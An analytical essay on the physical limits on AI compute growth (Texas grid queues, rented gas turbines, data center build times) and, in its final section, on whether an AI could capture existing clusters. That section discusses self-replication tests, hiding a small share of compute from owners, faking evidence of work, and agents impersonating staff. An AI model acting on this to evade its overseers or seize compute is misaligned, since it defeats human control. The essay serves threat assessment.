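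The environmental pause ended in mid-November. One of the first permits issued afterwards was an air permit for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But the grid pause apparently continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign as of November 28 that ERCOT or the commission had lifted it. ERCOT's reports were due on December 10, and the commission planned to discuss them a week later.

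Even if the pause ended then, it would have lasted four and a half months. It had also shortened the rest of the schedule, because ERCOT now had to finish checking the projects before it could begin the group study. If the study began after the December meeting, less than four months would remain before the April deadline, instead of the original eight.

The pause could also last longer than the audit. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data center approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. She takes office in January 2027.

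### Why 474 gigawatts is too high

When Abbott announced the pause, large electricity users were asking ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The highest demand the Texas grid had ever served was 91 gigawatts, on July 22, 2026 (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

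The total can't be a forecast of what companies will build. If all the data center requests were for AI, they would provide more than 300 gigawatts of IT power after cooling and other losses. At Epoch AI's flat rate, that would cost around $12 trillion. It would also require more than twenty times as many accelerators as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and nobody could supply that many within ERCOT's planning period.

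Requesting power has been much easier than building a facility that would use it, and a developer can file similar requests in several places before choosing one. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, now makes developers disclose duplicate requests. Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

ERCOT's provisional classification in September gives a better idea of the number of serious projects:

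| ERCOT's category | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, which needs no further allocation of capacity | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load, which may get all, some or none of its request | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The categories add up to slightly more than 474 gigawatts because they come from a later count. About 13% of the capacity was in the first category, and not all of that is new demand, because base load includes sites that are already running. However, some excluded projects may be real but too late for this batch.

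Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* suggests asking which stage each project has reached: requesting power, qualifying, completing the studies, signing a contract, receiving an allocation or switching on. Even a contract doesn't guarantee a date. The utility AEP had 41 gigawatts under contract but warned that the timing would depend on available resources.

Because the headline total is inflated, the grid is less oversubscribed than it appears, and a well-prepared project has a better chance of being connected than one in five or ten. But speculative requests still delay serious ones, since engineers have to sort and study them.

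### Gas turbines in Memphis

A developer that can't wait for grid power can generate its own on site. The best-known example is Colossus, the data center that xAI, now SpaceXAI, set up in 2024 in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee.

xAI had the servers ready within months, but the local utility could at first supply only a fraction of the power they needed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that supplies the utility, approved 150 MW for the site in November 2024, and a new substation to deliver it was ready the following spring. Until then xAI relied heavily on rented gas turbines mounted on trailers. Crews could bring them in by road and connect them to a gas supply, so xAI could run its chips for the better part of a year before the full grid supply arrived. It also installed large Tesla batteries, which smooth out the sudden swings in demand that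 training causes.

The turbines soon led to a dispute. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed them, counted 35 in aerial photographs and estimated their combined capacity at about 420 MW, nearly three times the new grid supply. xAI had no air permit for them. Local officials treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without one, while the center argued that federal law allowed no such exemption. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in June that it intended to sue. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totalling 247 MW. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines on the site of an old power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and faced similar objections.

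xAI avoided the wait for a grid connection and, for about a year, the wait for an air permit, but it still depended on other companies' supply chains. Caterpillar's Solar Turbines division had made many of the turbines, rental firms owned them, and a pipeline delivered the gas. People drove the trailer-mounted turbines to Memphis, connected them and kept them running.

Renting turbines was fast for xAI because the machines already existed. But the stock of rental turbines is limited. The ones in Memphis averaged about 12 MW each, so a gigawatt would take more than 80 of them, plus spares for maintenance. Once a few large customers have rented what is available, the next one has to outbid them or order new turbines from a factory.

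A permanent power station takes more work. NRG, a power company, has proposed a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant for a data center in Texas. BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* reports that NRG expects the plant to create well over 1,000 construction and operating jobs. The project is also in the Batch Zero study, because a site that connects to the grid isn't exempt even if it has its own plant.

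### Using less of the grid

A site can also connect sooner by needing less from the grid. ERCOT's new rules offer two ways to do this.

The first is for sites with their own generation. ERCOT works out how much power the grid could reliably deliver if all the site's generators were off, and this becomes the limit on what the site may draw from outside. The demand that ERCOT allows for the whole site is then the smallest of three numbers:

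- the demand that the developer requested
- the limit on grid power plus the capacity of the site's generators
- 90% of the demand that would make the grid unstable with the generators off

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW and installs 600 MW of turbines, and the grid can reliably supply 300 MW. The second number is then 900 MW. If a 900 MW load would make the grid unstable there, the third number is 810 MW, so the site gets 810 MW. This limit matters because a fault could shut down all the turbines at once, and the grid would then have to supply the servers' full demand until something disconnected them. Only a site with no grid connection avoids this limit, and it needs enough spare generators to cover its own breakdowns.

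The second option is to let ERCOT cut the site's demand. ERCOT sets a lower level that the grid can always serve and a higher one that the site may use when nearby lines have room. When those lines are overloaded, ERCOT reduces the site to the lower level. This lets a data center use spare capacity before the transmission companies finish their upgrades. During a cut, copies of a model could pause or move to another site, and a training run could save its progress and continue later, though the owner would lose some use of expensive chips. When the commission approved the rules in June 2026, ERCOT still needed 8 to 12 months to adapt its software for this option.

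Batteries can make such cuts less disruptive. To replace 500 megawatts for four hours, a site needs batteries that hold 2 gigawatt-hours. They have to recharge afterwards, so they help with short peaks but can't replace a power station.

Converting an old factory, power station or cryptocurrency mine can also save time, because the site may already have a substation, transformers and a high-voltage line. Galaxy's Helios campus, for example, started as a bitcoin mine. But few such sites have close to a gigawatt of power, and other developers are looking for them too.

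An owner could also spread the demand over many small sites. Fourteen data centers of 74 MW would total slightly more than a gigawatt, and each would be below ERCOT's threshold for both the group study and the August pause. Each would still need a local connection and its own transformers, and ERCOT also collected information on sites of this size in its audit. Like Claude's scattered Trainium2 chips, these sites would suit inference better than training.

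### What money and political backing could change

The deposit, the queue, the air permit and the pause are all legal limits, and officials can change them quickly. ERCOT stopped its approvals on the day the governor's letter arrived, although the seventeen projects waiting to switch on had already passed all the technical checks. Officials could just as quickly grant an exemption or a faster permit to an AI whose operators had strong political support.

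An AI couldn't simply buy political support, though. Data centers in Texas drew opposition from both Democrats and Republicans in 2026, and the governor who imposed the pause lost to a candidate who promised a stricter one. Legal limits also become harder to avoid as a project grows. The company behind a gigawatt site has to tell ERCOT who owns the site, and named officers have to swear to much of the evidence before a notary. That would be awkward for an AI using a false company, even if it had plenty of money.

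A single buyer can get around a shortage of transformers or turbines by paying more, but the industry as a whole is limited by how many are made. A gigawatt is only about a twentieth of the turbine capacity that GE Vernova planned to make each year. A buyer willing to pay far more than the usual price could probably get that much from someone else's order, the rental market or a cancelled project. Owners of AI data centers can outbid most other customers because power is a fairly small part of their costs. But higher bids mainly change who gets the equipment. Raising total output takes new factories and trained workers, and the sceptics' comparison with chipmaking is fair on that point.

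However much the buyer pays, crews still have to pour foundations, put up lines, install transformers and test the protection systems before anyone can safely switch on a gigawatt of power. More crews and better planning can shorten the work, but it still takes many months in a new location.

The grid is therefore a weak obstacle to an AI that can direct people and needs one gigawatt. Memphis shows that a determined company can power a few hundred megawatts in months with rented equipment, and reaching a gigawatt the same way might take a year or two. The obstacle is much stronger for an AI that needs dozens of gigawatts in the same time, because it would require a large share of the world's output of turbines and transformers. Money and political favor would not help an AI that had to do without people. It would need machines that could wind transformers, cast turbine blades and repair power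 lines, as well as everything required to make the chips.

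## Building the data center

Building a data center takes much less specialised knowledge than building a fab. Ordinary construction trades, which exist in any large economy, do most of the work. A gigawatt site is hard to build mainly because thousands of workers and billions of dollars' worth of equipment have to reach the same place at the right time.

### From cleared land to running chips

The developer first needs land and permission to build on it. Getting both may take only a few months where officials want the project. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Microsoft on its first data center in Wisconsin, reports that the county board approved the project 18 to 1 in April 2023. Construction began that August.

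Crews then clear the ground, pour the foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof and walls. The buildings are simple. At Stargate Abilene, each is a single-story hall of about 480,000 square feet (45,000 square metres) with walls of insulated metal panels. The filing for Building 3 on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a construction cost of $292 million. Epoch AI estimates that each building costs about $3.9 billion with chips and all other equipment. Since construction is less than a tenth of that, developers have good reason to pay extra for speed.

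Electricians next install transformers, switchgear, backup generators and large amounts of cable. Pipefitters connect the chillers, which remove heat from the cooling loop, and in some designs cooling towers, which release that heat into the air. Technicians then roll in the racks, tall cabinets full of servers, and connect them to power, cooling and the network. In the last stage, *commissioning*, engineers test all these systems together before handing the building over.

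Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, but it can take longer. Building 11 at New Carlisle had its roof by May 2025, but Epoch AI counts it as operational only from late December. On a large campus, some crews finish one building while others pour the foundations of the next.

### The workforce at Abilene

Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene campus, had about 2,000 people working there each day in March 2025 and expected nearly 5,000 once it added six buildings to the first two (Crusoe, 2025). Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* later put the figure at more than 5,600. When the last building's frame was up, the company thanked 7,000 workers, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. If the workforce averaged around 4,000 over the whole project, the campus took roughly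 10,000 worker-years.

Microsoft (2025) lists the main trades on its Wisconsin sites as electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, carpenters, structural iron and steel workers, concrete workers and earth movers. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* that Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak. Rosendin would have needed more if it had not built 60% of the electrical equipment as modules in a factory. Crusoe also had equipment on site before the electricians needed it, and the city issued permits quickly.

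### Colossus and the 122 days

Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, is the usual example of fast construction. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built the site in 122 days after hearing that the job would take 24 months.

The claim is roughly right for the period it covers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and lists 100,000 H100s in place on September 2, 131 days later. xAI may have started its count nine days later than Epoch AI. However, Epoch AI's September figure probably comes from xAI's own announcement, and the chips didn't all start at once. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* says that xAI founder Elon Musk first turned the cluster on in July, while Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 chips were running on August 11. IT-Online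 reports that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, presumably on part of the cluster.

xAI began with several advantages. It moved into a disused Electrolux factory and didn't have to pour foundations or put up a frame and roof. The site had a small grid connection, which supplied 8 MW in July 2024. Lockwood, who keeps notes on the cluster, adds that the substation could have served up to 50 MW and that a 16-inch gas main fed the site's generators. Since 100,000 H100s need about 139 MW of IT power, most of the electricity had to come from those generators.

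xAI probably also ordered its chips before work began, unless Nvidia moved it up the queue. Buyers of H100s were waiting tens of weeks for delivery, yet xAI had 25,000 running less than 16 weeks into the project.

The 122 days also exclude the site search, negotiations with the city and the permanent power supply. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates full operation of the first phase to May 1, 2025, when a new substation was supplying 150 MW. By that measure, the first phase took just over a year. Some of the early equipment was also temporary. In September 2025 xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI's estimate of the site's usable IT power fell from 340 MW to 268 MW until November.

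xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Epoch AI has that number online only in mid-February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000, though xAI may again have started its count later.

At Abilene, crews started on open land and took much longer. They began clearing it at the end of May 2024, and the first building, with 103 MW of IT power, was fully running about 16 months later. Colossus 1 had reached a somewhat larger capacity in just over four months. Crusoe (2025) says it energized the first two Abilene buildings within a year, but that only means it connected them to power. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the second building was not fully running until December. Even this site had a head start, since it already had a substation from 2022, which its owners expanded to 200 MW.

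### How long a gigawatt takes

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how long three sites took to go from the first land clearing to nearly a gigawatt of IT power.

| Site | Starting point | Clearing began | Early capacity | Close to a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Open land | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
| Stargate Abilene | Open land with a substation | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
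| Colossus 2 | Existing building | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |

Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which puts it ahead of New Carlisle as the largest known site.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that xAI built in six months at Colossus 2 what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at Abilene. Epoch AI's dates also show a large gap, but part of it is because xAI started with an existing building. The president of Rosendin claims that the Abilene team works three or four times as fast as anyone else. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's New Carlisle site, which reached a higher capacity in less time.

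Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total facility power, including cooling. In November 2025 that range depended partly on projections, and the sites in the table took longer than expected. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach one gigawatt in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Its later estimates, with its usual allowances for overheads, put the dates at March, June and November. Colossus 2 took nearly 16 months, rather than the 12 that xAI had projected.

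Developers' own dates can be much less accurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the announcements for a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. The developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows crews hadn't finished the foundations. Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the same report.

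The next gigawatt sites look no faster to build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five more Stargate campuses, each with 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts of facility power. Construction on them began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projects that all five will be complete in the last quarter of 2028, about three years later.

### Shortages of workers and local opposition

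Workers came to Abilene from across the country. Rosendin's crews in West Texas came from 37 states. Meta's site in northern Louisiana shows why local hiring isn't enough. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, published by IBEW, the main American electricians' union, reports that Meta expected 5,000 construction jobs there, while the union's local branch had 500 members, nearly all of whom already had work if they wanted it.

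Travelling crews can't staff every campus at once. According to Classet, Associated Builders and Contractors, an employers' association, estimated in January 2026 that American construction would need 349,000 additional workers that year and 456,000 in 2027. Those figures cover all construction, and employers have an interest in stressing a shortage. But data centers put unusual pressure on the supply of electricians, since electrical work makes up 45 to 70% of the cost of building one, by a union estimate that Classet also quotes. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so higher wages attract electricians from other projects much sooner than they produce new ones.

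This shortage of electricians affects the sceptical argument differently from the shortage at TSMC in Arizona, because a single determined buyer can outbid hospitals and office developers for electricians, just as it can for turbines. But an AI that had to do without people would need machines that could do about 10,000 worker-years of varied physical work for one campus.

Opposition to data centers also spread in 2026. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the seven Stargate sites is planned, banned future data centers, and residents opposed another Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. Neither had much effect on Stargate as a whole. The Lordstown site was to have less than 0.3 gigawatts of Stargate's total of more than 9, and by March crews in Michigan were already working on the foundations of a 1.4-gigawatt campus. The opposition reached national politics. Gallino, a Wharton operations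 professor, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data center construction and that Florida Governor Ron DeSantis campaigned against proposed sites.

When one town bans a project, the developer mostly moves to another, as when xAI put its turbines across the state line. A statewide halt like the Texas grid pause is harder to avoid. Building unions have defended projects in town meetings and statehouses, according to Fortune (2026). One union told Fortune it had members on more than 90% of American data center projects. A survey by a contractors' association suggests only about a third of the workforce is unionized, but a union needs only a few members on a project to have a stake in it.

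### Lead times grow with size

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Lead time here runs from planning a project to releasing the AI model that comes out of it. The estimate follows from the new kinds of work that larger investments require:

| Work required | Investment in compute | Lead time |
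|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly expanding a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds four to five years, which fits the rule. The same article also mentions 8 months per step and calls 4 months plausible, without explaining why these differ from the headline figure. The article doesn't count the time needed to train enough workers.

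The delays add up if investors wait to see how each expansion pays off before funding the next. On the mid-2025 trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and Epoch AI calculates that lengthening lead times would push this back to about 2035. But developers have been less cautious, starting work on all the other Stargate sites before Abilene was complete. An AI with a backer willing to spend this way could avoid the waits between projects, though each project would still have a lead time.

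### A critical path for one gigawatt

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer orders a campus in Texas with one gigawatt of IT power and a new grid connection. It needs about 460,000 GB200-class chips and ten Abilene-type buildings. Work on the chips, the buildings and the power supply can happen at the same time, so the campus opens when the slowest of the three is ready.

Abilene is a reasonable model for the construction schedule. Work there started five months after the contractors formed their team. The six later buildings took about 20 months, including racks and testing, from the first construction start to the completion date Epoch AI estimates. Constructing ten buildings in the same time would require more crews.

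The chip figure is a guess. Buying tens of thousands of chips has taken about half a year, and the calculation allows about a year to buy nearly half a million, plus three months to install them. Memory makers are sold out, so a new customer might wait longer or have to outbid another buyer. The power figures assume that ERCOT opens its next group study in July 2027 and then keeps to the pace it originally planned for the first.

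| | Steps | Total | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 months to make and deliver, 3 to install | 15 months | March 2028 |
| Building | 5 months for land, design and permits, 20 to build, equip and test | 25 months | January 2029 |
| Grid power | 7 months until the study opens, 9 until ERCOT allocates power, 24 to 36 for equipment and construction | 40 to 52 months | April 2030 to April 2031 |

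The campus can't open until the grid can supply its power, which will be well after the chips and the building are ready. Even if the chips arrived on the first day and the building went up overnight, the campus could not open before April 2030.

A developer that can't wait that long can rent turbines instead, which takes 18 months for a gigawatt by a middle estimate. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that the on-site gas plant at Abilene took 13 months to build. With rented turbines, the building becomes the slowest part, and the campus opens after 25 months. The next table shows what the developer would gain by halving the time for each part, using the lower figure of 40 months for the grid.

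| Change | Opening with grid power | Opening with rented turbines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 months | 25 months |
| Chips in half the time | 40 months | 25 months |
| Building in half the time | 40 months | 18 months |
| Power in half the time | 25 months | 25 months |
| All three in half the time | 20 months | 12.5 months |

Getting the chips in half the time would not change either opening date. Faster construction would help only the developer with its own turbines. That developer would open 7 months sooner rather than 12.5, because the turbines would then take the longest. xAI did something similar at Colossus 2, where it used an existing building and nearby turbines to reach 946 MW in 16 months.

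The result with turbines is sensitive to smaller items. A developer that needed new large transformers and faced the usual wait would open after 30 months, however fast it built. To open sooner, it would have to find transformers in stock or buy them from another project.

Better planning could shorten design work, permit applications and the computer modeling that the grid operator requires. It could also bring forward orders for transformers and switchgear, move more assembly into factories and keep crews from waiting for each other. In the grid case, an AI that did nine months of studies in a few days would bring the earliest opening forward from April 2030 to July 2029. That would save a lot of time, but the grid would still be the slowest part.

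Planning can't change when ERCOT opens its next study or make a county board vote sooner. It also can't do much about the months a factory needs to make a transformer, the hours electricians spend on each connection, or the fixed waits for concrete and final tests.

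## Could an AI take over computers that already exist?

An AI that captured a working data center would get its chips, power and buildings at once, without the lead times for new capacity. The case for capture has four premises:

1. The world already has enough AI chips for the AI's purposes.
2. The AI can gain control of them through software.
3. The owners would not notice, or could not respond.
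4. The machines would keep working afterwards.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were probably running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

The stock has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If that growth continued, they would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. With a three-month delay for installation, roughly 40 million would be running at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

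An older forecast gives a similar figure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but most of the stock is so new that this makes little difference.

The leading developers' computing power has probably grown faster than the industry's. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which it estimated would give them about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic nearly 5 million. A one-gigawatt site with a million H100-equivalents is now only part of a leading developer's capacity.

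There are enough chips in total, but a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American owners together had 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. That left 4 to 5 million for everyone else outside China, from SpaceXAI to small rental firms.

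Most of the chips are also in the United States. By Epoch AI's count from customs records, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. An AI that wanted a large cluster beyond the reach of the American government would have few to choose from. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

This concentration would help an AI, since controlling one company's systems could give it millions of chips. But these companies can also afford the best security, and a government that wanted to stop the AI would only have to contact a few of them.

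The chips aren't interchangeable either. Nearly 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs, which need different low-level software from Nvidia's GPUs. An AI that runs on one type would have to adapt its code to run on the other, though a system able to capture a data center could probably do that.

### How many copies a cluster could run

Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that an AI no more intelligent than people could still overpower them through sheer numbers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies.

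Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Cotra. He assumes that training the system takes 10^30 operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

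Running all 317 million copies at once would take about 16 million H100s at full speed, roughly as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. This assumes that each H100 does 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, the maximum given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Karnofsky was imagining a system trained around 2036, when he expected far more compute to be available.

Known training runs have been much smaller. The largest that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. That many operations would run about 160,000 copies for a year. But a developer's chips can do far more operations in a year than one training run takes. In theory, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done about 200 times as many operations in a year as Grok 4's training took.

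For capture, it makes more sense to start from the size of the cluster:

copies = H100-equivalents × (1.979 × 10^15) × share of full speed ÷ 10^14

A model needs about two operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each of its active parameters, the internal numbers it uses for that token. At 10^14 operations per second, a model with a trillion active parameters could write about 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person types. Chips rarely reach full speed when they run models, so the last column of the table assumes 20% of full speed.

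| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Copies at full speed | Copies at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a million-H100 site | 10,000 | 198,000 | 40,000 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 22 million | 4.4 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 34 million | 6.9 million |

Even at 20%, Colossus 2 could run more copies than the United States has active and reserve military personnel, going by the comparisons in Karnofsky's post.

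The formula leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate how many copies of a model newer chips can run.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of what they could achieve. Karnofsky assumes that each one can do any job a person can do from a computer. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*. If a model makes the same mistakes every time, four million copies of it would also achieve much less than four million people, because people can correct each other.

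### Scattered chips

The easiest chips to capture are probably the least protected, such as gaming cards in homes and small office servers, but a large model would run very badly on them.

Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of them active for any one token, and each parameter takes one byte of memory. The model then fills 10 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of the model takes 125 of them, or 16 servers with eight each. With 24-gigabyte gaming cards, it would take 417.

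If the cards are in 417 homes, every token has to pass through all of them in turn. At 20 milliseconds for each step over the internet, one token takes more than eight seconds. The cards can work on many requests at once, but the slowest connection limits the total. If each home has to send 32 kilobytes per token and can upload 20 megabits per second, the whole chain produces about 76 tokens a second. The 16 servers in one building would produce around 25,000 tokens a second, even at 20% of full speed.

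An AI could use a smaller version of itself that fits on one accelerator, but that version would be less capable. It could also look for small data centers with a few hundred accelerators each, where the full model would run well.

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that AI safety researchers were giving too little attention to AIs that spread and maintain copies of themselves without human help. He feared that the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Critics replied that more copies doing more work would be easier to detect, and that the authorities could more easily stop such an AI from paying for computers than from committing crimes.

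One participant in that debate argued more narrowly that even a concerted international effort might fail to shut down every rogue AI, because so many accelerators are in private hands and untracked. If the authorities found one group of copies, other independent groups could survive. But he did not claim that rogue AIs would get 5% or more of all GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company. He expected their position to worsen over time, as the makers of newer chips took more care over who bought them.

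Five percent of the 40 million H100-equivalents running in late 2026 would be 2 million, which is more than OpenAI had a year earlier but probably less than half of what Anthropic has now. So an AI could be very hard to remove without ever reaching frontier scale. It might still do a lot of harm, and 40,000 copies that nobody can find would be a serious problem for any police force.

### Rented servers

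An AI could also use cloud servers, which have the right chips and fast connections. Karnofsky suggests that it could rent them through human allies or by posing as an ordinary customer. Renting in either way would count as direction, while hijacking an existing customer's account would count as capture.

Either way, the cloud provider controls the machines. It meters their use and can cut off a customer who doesn't pay or whose account looks suspicious. A million H100s would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, so an AI using that many would need a huge number of small accounts or a few very conspicuous ones.

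There may not be much spare computing capacity to rent. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. An AI that hijacked computers would have to take much of its capacity from customers who were already using it, and they would complain.

An AI that rented computers would be more dangerous in a world that had deliberately limited human-level AI to a small share of its computers. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman, who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, describing such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped copy could rent a few servers, earn money with them and rent more, with much of the world's compute still available to it. But in 2026 chip buyers were not leaving large amounts of compute idle, and developers were already using theirs to run as many copies as they could find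 customers for.

### A developer's own cluster

The clusters that developers already use are the only existing computers that would give an AI frontier-scale compute in one step if it captured them. They have enough chips, fast links between them and a large power supply. The AI would also already be running there, so it would not have to copy itself elsewhere. Copying a 10-terabyte model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take more than two hours, and the transfer might attract attention.

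An AI can run on a cluster without controlling it. A scheduler program assigns jobs to chips, the owner's management software controls who may use the servers, and separate systems run the pumps, fans and switchgear. Staff can also operate circuit breakers and valves by hand.

AI developers often rent the computers they use. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, whose own AI business competes with Anthropic. A version of Claude that took over the site would have to deceive both Anthropic and SpaceX, which can see how much power the site draws. A takeover would be simpler for an AI at Google or Meta, which mostly own the chips their AI labs use.

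### Getting in through software

Karnofsky believes that security holes are widespread and that competent people can find many of them. If he is right, a large number of AI copies searching day and night would find many more.

In tests, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, found that AI models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as warning that a rogue AI would soon be able to "copy itself to thousands of computers around the world". The article also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert, who thinks the result may look less alarming in practice because many test environments are like "soft jelly". Real companies have defences that models don't face in such tests.

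Thousands of computers would also have far less computing power than a frontier cluster. If an AI took over 5,000 servers with eight H100s each, it would have 40,000 chips, or 4% of a million-chip cluster. Most computers have no accelerators and couldn't run a large model.

The Palisade test gave the models a suitable environment, but in October 2026 agents targeted a real organisation. Epoch AI reported three events involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which AI agents in a safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data and gained no compute, and even full control of the website would not have given them a cluster. One failed attempt is weak evidence about what more capable systems could do, but it does show that agents will sometimes make such attempts.

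Rohlf (2024) is more sceptical about replication in general. He complains that people who fear it rarely analyse the computer science, the economics, or the security limits that constrained similar autonomous systems. Size is one important difference from earlier self-spreading programs. A computer worm can be small enough to run on almost any machine it reaches, while a large AI model needs terabytes of memory and expensive chips.

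Still, it would be unwise to rely on computer security to stop an AI that is much better than people at finding security weaknesses. The argument against capture is stronger if it is based on what would happen after such an AI got into a large operator's systems.

### Would the owners notice?

Karnofsky answers that the AI could fake the evidence. The company's staff would see all its AI systems apparently working on profitable projects, while the AIs were actually using the servers for their own plans.

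An AI would find it difficult to take over a whole cluster, because people are waiting for the cluster's output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has around a billion users. If an AI diverted most of the compute that serves them, answers would slow down or stop. If it took compute from research and training instead, staff would notice that results from their experiments were missing.

A small share would be much easier to hide. Staff might blame a 1% loss on faulty equipment or inefficient software. On a site with a million H100-equivalents, 1% would be enough to run around 40,000 copies of the AI, which could do a lot of planning and research. But the other 99% of the cluster would still be doing the owner's work. The AI could use much of the cluster without being noticed only if its own projects looked like work that the company had ordered.

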